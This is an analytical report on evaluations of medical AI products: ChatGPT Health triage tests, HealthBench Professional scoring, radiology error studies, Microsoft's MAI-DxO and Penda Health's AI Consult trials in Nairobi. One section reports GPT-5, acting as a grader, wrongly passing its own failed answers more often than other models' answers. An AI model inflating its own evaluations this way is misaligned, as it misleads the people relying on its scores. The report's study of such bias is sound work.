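### OpenAI's objection and the newer models

An OpenAI spokesperson told Healthcare Brew that the study was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios". According to Medical Economics, the company argued that people use ChatGPT Health in conversations where they can answer follow-up questions. OpenAI added that few people had access yet and that it was still improving the product before a wider release. These replies did not include an under-triage rate from real conversations.

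Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues tested part of OpenAI's argument in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026). They could not access ChatGPT Health in Australia, so they gave the 60 original vignettes, in one of the 16 variants, to six newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They changed how the patient wrote and how the model had to answer.

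| Patient's message | Model's answer | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | A letter, with an explanation | 17% |
| Original wording | Free text | 35% |
| Rewritten in a patient's style | Free text | 50% |
| Rewritten in a patient's style | A letter only | 21% |

Models scored worse when they could answer freely, contrary to what OpenAI's argument would suggest. But every free-text answer scored as a failure in the rewritten cases advised the patient to seek care the same day. The original scale has no level for same-day care, so the AI judges scored this advice as "within 24 to 48 hours". Many answers also advised going to the emergency department under certain conditions, such as a high blood sugar reading. A physician who reviewed two of these answers considered both safe.

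An earlier version of the paper argued that natural messages restored the models' performance, based on cases created for the study with AI help. In that experiment, GPT-5.2 chose emergency care for asthma in 4 of 25 responses when it had to pick a letter and in all 25 when it could write freely. The overall effect reversed with the original Mount Sinai cases, and a later version withdrew the general claim.

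Their results suggest that the 52% figure may not apply to chatbots in general. With the original prompts, all six newer models told the ketoacidosis patient to go to the emergency department every time. They did so for the asthma case without measurements in only 4 of 12 responses, although the reviewing physician disagreed with the original study that such patients clearly needed emergency care. In a separate check of all 16 variants of that asthma case, GPT-5.2 chose emergency care 16 times and Claude Opus 4.6 seven times, whereas ChatGPT Health had done so once.

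None of this shows that ChatGPT Health was safe. Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test the product, and the models they tested also received no reply from the patient. They say the most important missing experiment is a test that gives scripted answers to the model's questions.

*CARE-Bench* comes closer to a conversation by revealing 500 cases in stages and checking the advice after each message. When the right step was to ask for more information, the 11 models did so only 19% of the time, or 33.5% with a short instruction to be brief, safe and focused on action. This casts doubt on the assumption that models will ask for what they need. Without that instruction, GPT-5.5 missed 15.7% of the urgent cases and wrongly recommended urgent care in 18.3% of the others. Hua and colleagues built their cases from existing medical dialogues and doctors' questions, limited the length of answers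 and used GPT-5.5 to classify them, so these rates may not match those of ChatGPT Health.

Tests in single fields also suggest that newer models still miss some emergencies. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports that ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged high-risk breathing problems in 4 of 50 responses, compared with 11 of 50 for Grok 4.1. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), the chatbots under-triaged 23 emergency cases and gave high confidence ratings every time, so users can't rely on a confident answer being correct.

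OpenAI's own tests suggest progress. In *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), a panel of physicians preferred GPT-5.5 Instant's answers to those that other physicians had written with unlimited time and internet access, and found that the model missed fewer warning signs. This is good evidence about the quality of written answers, but OpenAI did not publish how often the model under-triaged emergencies.

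### When members of the public use the models

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne et al., 2026), a study led from the University of Oxford, tested how well 1,298 UK adults could use models for this kind of advice. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, in the control group, any source they would normally use at home. Most of the controls used a search engine or a trusted site such as the NHS website. Each participant imagined having the symptoms in one or two of ten written scenarios, then named possible conditions and chose one of five actions, from self-care to calling an ambulance.

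When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. They were no better than the controls at choosing an action and worse at naming a condition.

In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and the user mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those. Models named a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of conversations, but users often left it out of their final answer. The models could also be inconsistent. When two people described a bleed around the brain in very similar words, one response recommended emergency care and the other suggested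 lying down in a dark room.

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, using models from that year. Even without a user involved, those models chose the wrong action in over 40% of cases, which limited how much they could help. Newer models may do better. The participants were also not ill, and someone in real pain might describe it more fully, or might panic and leave more out. The study is strong evidence that a model's score alone cannot replace a test with users, but it is a poor guide to how much ChatGPT helps people now.

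Replacing the participants with AI-simulated patients did not solve the problem. The simulated patients chose the right action more often than real people did, and their results poorly predicted which scenarios real people would find difficult.

Newer research has begun to follow real patients. *More than Decision Support* (2026) followed 25 patients for four weeks as they used chatbots and visited clinics. This can show how people fit a chatbot into their care, but it can't provide a reliable estimate of how often chatbots miss emergencies, because the sample was small and its volunteers, who already used these tools, were too unlike the general public. Ranji, a hospital physician in San Francisco, argues in *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* that the decisive test will be real-world triage.

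### What the errors could mean for 1,000 users

Suppose 1,000 people describe new symptoms to a chatbot: 20 have an emergency, 480 need a doctor but not emergency care, and 500 could safely stay at home. The table applies error rates from the tests to this hypothetical group.

| Error rates used | Emergencies missed, out of 20 | People sent to care needlessly |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Health, asthma and ketoacidosis | 10 | 324 of 500 told to see a doctor when they could stay at home |
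| ChatGPT Health, all six emergencies | 3 | The same 324 |
| GPT-5.5 in *CARE-Bench*, without instructions | 3 | 179 of 980 told to seek urgent care |

The first two rows describe the same product in the same month. Changing only the mix of emergencies reduces the number missed from ten to three. The last row uses a broader definition of urgency that includes same-day care, so it does not show whether GPT-5.5 was better or worse than ChatGPT Health.

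At GPT-5.5's rates, 17 people would correctly receive urgent advice and 179 would receive it needlessly, so about one in 12 people given urgent advice would need it. If 100 of the 1,000 people needed urgent care instead of 20, the model would miss 16 of them and needlessly give urgent advice to 165 others.

These totals don't count the people harmed by the chatbot, because some users would ignore its advice and some would have stayed at home anyway. The Oxford controls also tended to underestimate how urgent their scenarios were. Measuring the product's effect would require an uplift study.

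### What a company should show

Before a release of this size, a company should publish how often the exact product under-triages each of many different emergencies, especially those that develop gradually. If the product under-triaged none of 300 separate cases, its true rate for similar cases would probably be below 1%. Sixteen near-identical versions of one asthma attack would count as little more than one case. Some tests should let the model ask questions and receive scripted answers. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) suggests also checking other behaviours, such as whether the model corrects a patient's unsafe plan.

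The company also needs a trial with members of the public, since neither exam scores nor simulated patients predicted the results of the Oxford study. Crisis notices need a separate test that adds irrelevant details, such as the normal blood results that coincided with the missing banner. OpenAI said physicians had tested its July version extensively before release, but its announcement included no under-triage rate or trial results.

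After release, OpenAI should repeat these tests whenever it changes the model and let outside researchers check a sample of the results. It monitors live health conversations and reported in June that the share of responses flagged for possible factual errors had fallen by 71% in two months. It did not publish the starting rate, so outsiders can't tell how many errors remain. A factually accurate answer can also be wrong about how urgently someone needs care. Some users connect their medical records, so OpenAI could ask for their consent to check whether those it advised to stay at home later needed emergency treatment. This would give much more direct evidence of harm than a count of factual errors.

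### Reported harms and lawsuits

The Mount Sinai researchers used invented patients, so they could find unsafe advice but not actual injuries. Lawsuits against OpenAI allege harm to real people. Fortune (2026) reports that seven lawsuits in California in 2025 alleged that ChatGPT had contributed to suicides and psychological harm. In January 2026, Axios' *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care* (2026) described pending cases from people who say that loved ones harmed or killed themselves after using ChatGPT.

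The California cases began before ChatGPT Health existed, so they can't be evidence about that product. The study of the product's crisis notices also can't establish what caused an earlier death. A court would need the person's conversations, as well as evidence of the safeguards in place at the time and of what else was happening in their life.

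## ChatGPT for Clinicians and scoring by physicians' criteria

ChatGPT for Clinicians is OpenAI's free assistant for medical professionals, who are better placed than ChatGPT Health users to notice a wrong answer. OpenAI launched it in April 2026 with a new test, HealthBench Professional, on which the assistant outscored physicians. The test measures how well an answer covers the points physicians think it should cover, but not how often an answer could seriously harm a patient.

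Physicians, pharmacists, physician assistants and nurses with advanced qualifications can use ChatGPT for Clinicians in the United States once OpenAI has verified them, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. TechTarget reports that it can draft referral letters and patient instructions, review care pathways and summarise research with citations. Clinicians can sign up on their own even if their employer has ChatGPT for Healthcare, OpenAI's product for organisations. Doctors may therefore use a different product from the one their hospital has tested.

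### From criteria to a score

HealthBench Professional follows HealthBench, a test OpenAI released in 2025. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, 262 physicians from 60 countries helped create the test's 5,000 health conversations, which cover 26 specialties and 49 languages. Each conversation has its own rubric, and the rubrics contain 48,562 criteria in all, about ten per conversation.

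The newer test has 525 cases, each a conversation between a clinician and an assistant in which the model has to write the next reply. Physicians wrote the conversations and reviewed them in several stages, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI introduces ChatGPT for Clinicians and HealthBench Professional*. The cases cover patient care, writing and documentation, and medical research. OpenAI deliberately made the test difficult, and the hardest conversations appear 3.5 times as often as they otherwise would.

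Each criterion carries points. Most describe something a good answer should contain, and some describe a mistake and carry negative points. The score for one answer is:

score = points for all the criteria that apply to the answer ÷ total positive points available

Suppose a doctor asks whether a patient on warfarin, a blood thinner, can take the antibiotic co-trimoxazole for a bladder infection. The assistant answers: "Avoid co-trimoxazole if you can. It strengthens warfarin and can cause serious bleeding. Nitrofurantoin is an alternative for a simple bladder infection." A rubric invented for this example might score the answer as follows.

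| Criterion | Points | Applies? |
|---|---|---|
| Warns that co-trimoxazole strengthens warfarin and can cause bleeding | +8 | Yes |
| Suggests a suitable alternative | +5 | Yes |
| Advises an early clotting test if the doctor uses co-trimoxazole anyway | +4 | No |
| Asks about kidney function before suggesting the alternative | +3 | No |
| Calls the two drugs safe together without precautions | −10 | No |

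The answer earns 13 of 20 points, or 65%. If it had missed the interaction, called the combination safe and still mentioned nitrofurantoin, it would have earned 5 − 10 = −5 points, or −25%. The overall score is the average over all cases, multiplied by 100, and a negative average counts as zero.

Long answers tend to meet more criteria, so HealthBench Professional also adjusts for length. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) gives the formula, in which *s* is the score as a fraction and *ℓ* is the number of characters:

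adjusted score = *s* − 0.0000294 × (*ℓ* − 2,000)

The invented answer has about 150 characters, so it gains 5.4 points and ends at 70.4. An answer of 5,000 characters would lose 8.8 points. The adjustment can change which model scores highest. On HealthBench Hard, which uses difficult cases from the older test and a steeper length penalty, KMed-31B outscored GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 before the adjustment and trailed both after it.

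*MDIA* (2026), which tests its authors' own diagnostic system on HealthBench Professional, objects that nobody has shown with clinicians that an answer's usefulness falls linearly with its length. References also count as extra characters, although doctors need them to check the answer. But a busy doctor may not finish a 5,000-character answer, so some length penalty makes sense.

### The model that marks the answers

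Physicians wrote the criteria for HealthBench Professional, and GPT-5.4 checks whether an answer meets them. It receives the conversation, the answer and the criteria without their point values, and returns a yes or no for each criterion.

Researchers check a grader by comparing its verdicts with those of physicians on a set of HealthBench answers. They measure agreement with an F1 score averaged over "met" and "not met", so a grader can't do well by always giving the more common verdict. A score of 1 means perfect agreement. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, found that the five graders they used as a reference all scored above 0.6, which is within the range OpenAI had reported for good graders. These graders still disagreed with physicians a good deal, though some disagreement is unavoidable because physicians also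 disagree with one another about such criteria.

Averaging thousands of verdicts largely cancels out random disagreement, but not bias towards one company's models. Pombal and colleagues compared 12 graders on HealthBench and found that GPT-5 gave its own answers a bonus of more than four points out of 100. When an answer failed a criterion, GPT-5 was about 54% more likely to wrongly pass it if the answer was its own than if it came from an unrelated model. The bias was stronger for criteria with negative points and for those about emergency referrals, where a missed fault can be dangerous. Some graders, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, showed no such preference. The exact size of the bonus is uncertain because the reference for all these comparisons was a majority vote of five models, not a panel of physicians.

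Repeating the scoring with a second grader has been only partly reassuring. *Health-SCORE* (2026) reached the same conclusions on HealthBench with GPT-4.1 and o3 as graders, but OpenAI made both, so a shared bias toward OpenAI's answers would not have shown up. In *MDIA*, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same system different scores, and telling the system to mind the length of its answers raised one score and lowered the other.

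### Scores at launch and since

Becker's Physician Leadership's *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks* reports the results that OpenAI published in April.

| Who or what answered | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians | 59.0 |
| GPT-5.4 alone | 48.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.8 |
| Physicians, with unlimited time and web access | 43.7 |
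| Grok 4.2 | 36.1 |

An accurate answer can lose many points by leaving things out, as the invented answer did, so a score of 59.0 doesn't mean that 41% of the answers were wrong.

ChatGPT for Clinicians scored 10.9 points higher than GPT-5.4, the model inside it, while GPT-5.4 alone led Claude Opus 4.7 by only 1.1 points. The other companies' models were tested without a comparable product around them, so the 12-point gap between ChatGPT for Clinicians and Claude is weak evidence of which company has the better model. The 1.1-point gap is also weak evidence, because it is smaller than the amount by which GPT-5 inflated its own scores as a grader. ChatGPT for Clinicians led physicians by 15.3 points, and inflation of that size would not erase this lead.

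By September, OpenAI was reporting higher scores for models without the clinicians' product, with 63.4 for GPT-6 Astra and 60.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol. It scored Claude Fable 5 at 60.9, the newer Fable 5.1 at 58.1, Claude Opus 5 at 56.4 and Gemini 3.8 Flash at 52.1. *KMed-31B Technical Report* reports a smaller gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5, at 59.1 and 57.8. Its figures are for models without extended reasoning, while OpenAI took each model's best result at any setting, so the smaller gap doesn't prove that OpenAI's comparison was unfair.

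In November, *InclusionMed* (2026) ran 22 models on the test eight times per case, again with GPT-5.4 as the grader. It breaks down the scores by the kind of medical skill each case requires.

| Model | Clinical decisions | Safety and ethics | Patient communication | Calculation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.6 | 62.5 | 82.0 | 56.3 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 62.9 | 59.9 | 78.5 | 51.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59.5 | 58.9 | 69.8 | 48.4 |
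| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57.5 | 48.4 | 68.4 | 51.1 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 52.8 | 51.0 | 64.4 | 54.0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 51.2 | 21.0 | 61.4 | 42.6 |

All six models did better at communicating with patients than at making clinical decisions. DeepSeek's model scored within about two points of Gemini's on decisions but 30 points below it on safety and ethics, so a buyer who looked only at an overall score could miss a serious weakness. Psychiatry scores also varied widely, from 23.0 to 70.2 among the ten models that *InclusionMed* analysed in detail. Some of these categories are small, with at most 32 cases on communication and 34 on calculation, so gaps of a few points there could easily be due to chance.

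### OpenAI's test and OpenAI's models

OpenAI wrote HealthBench Professional, chose the grader and sells the product that scored highest on it. *MDIA* points out that the launch paper gave only aggregate scores, without confidence intervals, individual answers, the grader's verdicts or the full settings for competitors' models. Outsiders therefore can't check the launch comparison case by case. As a rough estimate, if we assume that scores for single cases typically lie about 35 points from their average, the 95% margin of error for one model over 525 cases would be about three points in either direction.

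OpenAI has answered some of this by publishing the test, which let others run it. It also states that it followed the intended procedure for the Claude models in September, and that it used an answer from Opus 5 whenever Fable 5.1's provider blocked one. The substitution helped Anthropic's model if a blocked answer would otherwise have scored zero.

Public test items can enter the training data of later models, as McKinney and colleagues warn. Developers can also use rubrics of this kind as a reward in training, as *Health-SCORE* does, so part of a rising score may reflect practice at satisfying rubrics. Keeping a test private reduces the risk that models have trained on its content but doesn't remove it. For example, *InclusionMed* includes a private test of diagnostic reasoning with 312 cases adapted from case reports in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and a model may well have been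 trained on the original reports, including their diagnoses.

*InclusionMed* also can't show whether an OpenAI grader favours OpenAI's models. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol lead its medical reasoning ranking, which combines HealthBench Professional with the diagnostic cases. GPT-5.4 graded HealthBench Professional, and GPT-6.1 Sol graded the diagnostic cases. Astra leads Claude Opus 5.5 in this ranking by 3.3 points, again less than the bonus Pombal and colleagues measured for GPT-5.

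The answer format also weakens the comparison with physicians. According to The Decoder, OpenAI acknowledged when it released the original HealthBench that doctors don't normally write chat-style answers to medical questions. A specialist who gets the warfarin question from a colleague might reply "use nitrofurantoin", assuming that the colleague knows about the interaction and will check kidney function. That reply is often enough in practice, but it would earn five of the 20 points in the invented rubric. The length adjustment can return at most 5.9 points to a very short answer, much less than the answer can lose by missing one major criterion. Nobody has published how much of the 15.3-point gap comes from format.

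In OpenAI's later study, a separate panel of physicians, rather than a model, graded 3,500 responses for accuracy, completeness, communication and other qualities. The panel preferred GPT-5.5 Instant's answers to those written by physicians, and this result is hard to attribute to grader bias alone. But the physicians who wrote the competing answers were still working in the unfamiliar format, and OpenAI again ran the study itself.

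### What a high score supports

A high score on HealthBench Professional is good evidence that a model can write a thorough reply to a clinician's question when the conversation contains the relevant facts. A difference of a few points is much weaker grounds for choosing between two leading models. On the original HealthBench, eight models of very different sizes scored so similarly that *InclusionMed* dropped the benchmark from its ranking.

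A good written reply also doesn't mean that a model can carry out the work. *InclusionMed* ran the same models on PhysicianBench, in which an agent has to find information, place orders and document what it did in a simulated patient record system. A case counts as solved only if the agent passes every checkpoint. GPT-6 Astra had the advantage in written answers but solved 46 of 100 cases, while Claude Fable 5.1 solved 62 and Claude Opus 5.5 solved 61. Across the ten leading models, the typical failure rate was highest for carrying out actions (17.4% of checkpoints), compared with 12.8% for clinical reasoning.

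Even in written answers, seven of the ten models had their lowest pass rate on criteria about gathering and clarifying information, which a doctor might expect a good colleague to do. The kidney question in the warfarin case is a criterion of this type. If the patient's kidneys are failing, nitrofurantoin may not work and can cause nerve damage, but the question carries only three points and the answer would still score 65%.

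No score of this kind shows whether patients do better, which requires tests with real patients.

### The other 0.4%

OpenAI also reported a test closer to ordinary use, in which clinicians tried the product before launch in 6,924 conversations about patient care, documentation and research. Physicians rated 99.6% of the responses safe and accurate. This is consistent with the HealthBench Professional result, because that benchmark concentrates on hard cases and takes points off for omissions, while a response can count as safe and accurate without being complete.

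About 28 of the 6,924 responses must have failed. At the same rate, one million conversations would produce about 4,000 failures. Even if the tested conversations perfectly resembled later use, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 2,700 to 5,800 because of sampling error. They may not resemble it, since doctors who know they are testing a product may ask different questions from doctors who are in a hurry.

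Reviewers can also overlook faults. In the simulation described earlier, each error planted in AI-drafted replies to patients was missed by most of the primary care physicians. If OpenAI's reviewers noticed only half the faulty responses, a million conversations would contain about 8,000 faulty responses.

The severity of these failures matters more than their number. Over a million conversations, an assistant that is right 99.6% of the time would give 4,000 faulty answers. If 5% of those could cause serious harm, such as a tenfold overdose, it would give 200 dangerous answers. An assistant that is right only 99.0% of the time would give 10,000 faulty answers, but if 0.5% of them were that dangerous and the rest were slips such as an outdated reference, it would give 50 dangerous answers. OpenAI's announcement, as reported, does not break down the failures by severity, so nobody outside the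 company can tell which assistant its product resembles more.

An average score can also hide inconsistency. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), a survey, reports that worst-case performance on HealthBench was about a third lower than the average, and that emergencies were among the weak points. Those results are from 2025 models, but worst-case performance is still a useful measure because a doctor normally asks a question once and gets whichever answer the model happens to produce.

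### Counting harm separately from accuracy

Some researchers have begun to label errors by the harm they could do. In *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested 34 models on 200 multiple-choice radiology questions. A radiologist had marked every wrong option that could plausibly lead to meaningful harm, delay or serious mismanagement if a doctor acted on it. Choosing one of these counted as a high-risk error. A second radiologist, from outside the study, labelled all the options again without seeing the first radiologist's labels.

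Each model answered under six conditions. Four of them show the main pattern.

| What the model received | Correct | High-risk errors | High-risk share of all errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 73.5% | 12.0% | 45% |
| A short explanation by a clinician who knew the answer | 94.1% | 2.6% | 44% |
| Text from one search of a radiology reference site | 76.0% | 9.6% | 40% |
| A report from a multi-step search of the same site | 78.1% | 10.3% | 47% |

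The multi-step search produced more correct answers than the single search, but also slightly more high-risk errors. It had a higher rate of dangerous overconfidence (8.0% against 5.7%), in which a model consistently gives a harmful wrong answer when asked the same question many times. Anyone who chose between the two systems by accuracy would have picked the one with more dangerous mistakes. The differences are too small in a test of 200 questions to be a reason to avoid multi-step search, but they are a warning about judging systems by accuracy alone.

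The last column, calculated from the other two, shows that 40% to 47% of errors were high-risk in each of the four conditions. This qualifies the title's claim that safety and accuracy diverge. The clinician's explanation made the models safer mainly by reducing errors of every kind.

Wind and colleagues attribute 45% of the variation in high-risk errors to the deployment condition and only 8% to the model family (a series such as Qwen or Llama). This result and the 10.9-point gain of ChatGPT for Clinicians over GPT-5.4 both support the view that a hospital should test the whole product and not just the model. The choice of model may still matter, because the families mix small and large models and the 8% excludes differences within a family. Much of the effect of deployment also comes from the clinicians' explanations, which no real product could supply because the clinicians already knew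 the answers when they wrote them. The study covered 34 models that a hospital can run on its own computers, so it did not include GPT-5.4.

Omissions are harder to count than wrong choices. A multiple-choice test can't detect them, but a rubric can if its writers anticipate what might be missing. *WHBench* (2026), a test of advice on women's health, criticises HealthBench for not targeting particular ways of failing. Experts wrote a checklist for each WHBench question, and the grader starts by assuming that an answer fails. To count severe omissions, reviewers would also have to record what could happen to the patient if the doctor followed the answer as written. OpenAI could start by reviewing the 28 or so responses that failed before launch.

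The dangerous errors in the radiology study were concentrated in a few questions. On the 15 worst, between 53% and 97% of the models chose a high-risk option when given only the question. A second model would often have made the same mistake as the first, and combining the votes of three models did not produce fewer high-risk errors than the best of the three made alone. On a 100-point measure of how consistently a model repeats its answer, high-risk answers averaged 87.8, compared with 94.9 for correct ones. A clinician who asks ChatGPT the same question again would therefore learn little from getting the same reply.

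## Trials with clinicians: simulated cases and clinics in Nairobi

HealthBench Professional scores written answers, but a diagnosis usually takes several rounds of questions and tests, and the patient benefits only if a clinician acts on it. Microsoft tested its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, by having it question simulated patients. It correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard cases, compared with 36% for generalist physicians who had reference materials. Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, gave half its clinicians a tool called AI Consult, which checks their decisions during real visits. These clinicians made fewer errors than colleagues without the tool, but a later trial found no significant improvement in patient outcomes.

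### Questioning a simulated patient

MAI-DxO makes a language model act as a panel of doctors who propose diagnoses, argue about them and weigh the likely value of each test against its price. Microsoft's hard test cases for the system were 304 diagnostic puzzles from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Microsoft published the results in *Science* on 22 October 2026 and announced them in Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026).

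An earlier version of the study, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), describes the simulation. The physician or AI system receives a short summary of the case, then chooses to ask a question, order a test or give a final diagnosis. A language model called the gatekeeper has the full case report and reveals a finding only when asked for it. If the original doctors never ran the requested test, the gatekeeper invents a plausible result, because "not available" would hint that the test was unhelpful. Another model compares the final diagnosis with the published one.

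To estimate costs, the researchers assign a fixed price to physician visits and look up each test in a US price list. The total covers only the cost of reaching a diagnosis, and leaves out treatment and the consequences of a wrong diagnosis.

According to *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026), a Korean news report, the physicians were right in 22% of cases without reference materials and 36% with textbooks and internet searches. *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025) had advertised an accuracy more than four times that of experienced physicians, but those physicians had worked without such materials. The new result is 2.3 times as high as the score of physicians who could look things up.

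These physicians also worked alone, although hospitals normally give such cases to specialists or teams. Сизов (2026), in *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках*, notes that the comparison included neither. He adds that much of the system's improvement comes from stronger underlying models, and that the panel adds a further gain. The system got its best results with OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, so a hospital might get much of the benefit from a newer model alone.

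The journal cases all involve diseases unusual enough to publish, so they can't show how often MAI-DxO would pursue a rare disease in someone with a common one. The models may also have seen some of the published reports in training. On a separate set of more typical emergency cases, which is more relevant to ordinary practice, MAI-DxO was right in 80% of cases and physicians in 47%. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) describes another study of emergency diagnosis, in which an OpenAI model was right or nearly right in 67% of cases and physicians in 55%. The lead over physicians was 33 percentage points in the first study and 12 in the second, so its size depends on the cases, the model and the scoring.

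Microsoft tested MAI-DxO against physicians, but a hospital would probably give the system to its physicians to use. They might then reject a correct suggestion or abandon a correct diagnosis of their own. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out that the simulation did not show whether the system affects patients. Microsoft and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston are preparing a study with real patients.

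### A second check during the visit

Most of Penda's clinicians are clinical officers, who train for three years, complete a one-year internship and then see patients on their own. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how AI Consult checks their work. Whenever a clinician finishes an important part of the record, such as the diagnosis or the prescription, the software sends the notes so far to GPT-4o with instructions based on Kenyan guidelines. The model returns one of three colours. Green appears as a tick, yellow as a bell that the clinician may open or ignore, and red as a window that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing, but they may still reject the advice.

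In an example from NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, thought a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose had a cold. The tool showed a yellow alert about his fast heart rate, with advice to check his heart. She heard a murmur, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect.

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda randomly gave the tool to half the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. The study's abstract gives a total of 39,849 visits, but the two groups it compares add up to 39,579, a difference too small to matter.

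To count errors, 108 physicians (29 from Kenya) read the notes of 5,666 randomly chosen visits. They did not know that the study was about a tool, or which clinicians had it. They rated four parts of each visit from 1 to 5, and a 1 or 2 counted as a clinically meaningful error. The table covers the main period, from March onwards. The approximate error rates are calculated from the published relative reductions and numbers of visits.

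| Type of error | Without the tool | With the tool | Relative reduction | Absolute reduction | Visits per error avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 28% | 19% | 31.8% | 8.8 points | 11.3 |
| Choice of tests | 35% | 31% | 10.3% | 3.6 points | 27.8 |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16.0% | 5.5 points | 18.1 |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 12.7% | 7.2 points | 13.9 |

The widely reported reductions of 16% in diagnostic errors and 13% in treatment errors are therefore correct, but they are relative. Of 1,000 patients at Penda, about 345 would have a diagnostic error without the tool and 290 with it. The 55 avoided errors are 16% of 345, but only 5.5% of all visits. In a hospital where 50 of 1,000 visits involved a diagnostic error, the same 16% reduction would avoid eight errors, or one per 125 visits, compared with one per 18 at Penda. The tool reduced diagnostic errors by a larger percentage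 than treatment errors, but it prevented more treatment errors because they were more common.

The physicians judged notes without seeing the patients, which makes the result less certain. AI Consult prompted clinicians to write more, and by the end of the study their typical note had 600 characters, compared with 490 in the other group. A clinician who asked about a symptom but didn't record it could look careless, so part of the improvement may reflect fuller notes rather than better care. When two physicians rated the same visit, they agreed on whether there was an error only somewhat more often than they would by chance.

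OpenAI funded the study, chose the physicians and took part in the analysis. Ratings of the notes by OpenAI's own models showed a larger fall in treatment errors, of between 19% and 22%. Korom and colleagues acknowledge that the difference may be because a language model had also guided the clinicians as they wrote.

Patients reported similar outcomes whether or not their clinicians had the tool. In follow-up calls about a week later, 3.8% of those whose clinicians had it did not feel better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only about 39% of patients answered. Patients' feelings about a visit can also be a poor measure of its quality. Those who received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than those who received only appropriate ones (12.3%), perhaps because they got the medicine they wanted.

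### From installation to use

Penda had launched an earlier version in 2024 that gave advice only when a clinician clicked a button. Clinicians used it in about 60% of visits and often did not follow good advice. The 2025 version ran automatically, but at first this hardly helped. Penda tracked the share of visits that ended with a red alert unresolved in both groups. For clinicians without the tool, the software still ran and recorded alerts but hid them. Early on, the share was 35% to 40% in both groups.

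At Penda's clinics in Nairobi, the system slowed down when many clinicians used it at once, so advice arrived late. Some clinicians wrote their notes after sending the patient to the pharmacy, so changing a prescription meant calling the patient back. Others saw too many alerts, including requests for tests that Penda could not do.

Penda's engineers cut the average response time to under three seconds and adjusted the instructions for classifying an alert as red. Managers asked clinicians to write notes during the visit. Respected colleagues in each clinic coached the others, and every clinician with the tool saw their own rate of unresolved red alerts and how it compared with their peers'. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among those without it. Treatment errors fell by 4.3% in the first month, which is compatible with no effect, and by 12.7% in the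 main period. Penda made the technical changes and began the coaching at nearly the same time, so the study can't show which mattered more.

Visits took longer with the tool because of the extra checking, with a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 without it. Penda handles roughly 1,000 visits a day, so a difference of that size would add 57 hours of clinicians' time daily.

### The trial that measured patients' outcomes

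Bilal Mateen, who helped lead a later trial at Penda, said in GeekWire's *PATH launches landmark AI study in Africa* that the trial was meant to test whether the tool reduced unresolved symptoms, emergency admissions and deaths. He said he did not know the answer.

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, 2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers in 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult and followed their patients for 14 days. Kenyan family physicians who did not know which group each clinician was in decided which patients had a treatment failure, such as a return visit with unresolved symptoms, unplanned emergency care or a missed diagnosis. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the design or analysis.

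Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. These totals slightly favour the control group, but the main statistical result, which adjusts for differences between clinics and clinicians, was an odds ratio of 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), where a value below 1 favours the tool. The adjustment mattered because the groups were spread very unevenly across clinics. One clinic had 585 patients in the control group and 90 in the tool group, while another had 401 and 1,088. Comparing clinicians within the same clinic is sensible, but an effect whose direction depends on an adjustment is weak evidence of a benefit. After adjustment, the plausible effects range from 13 fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

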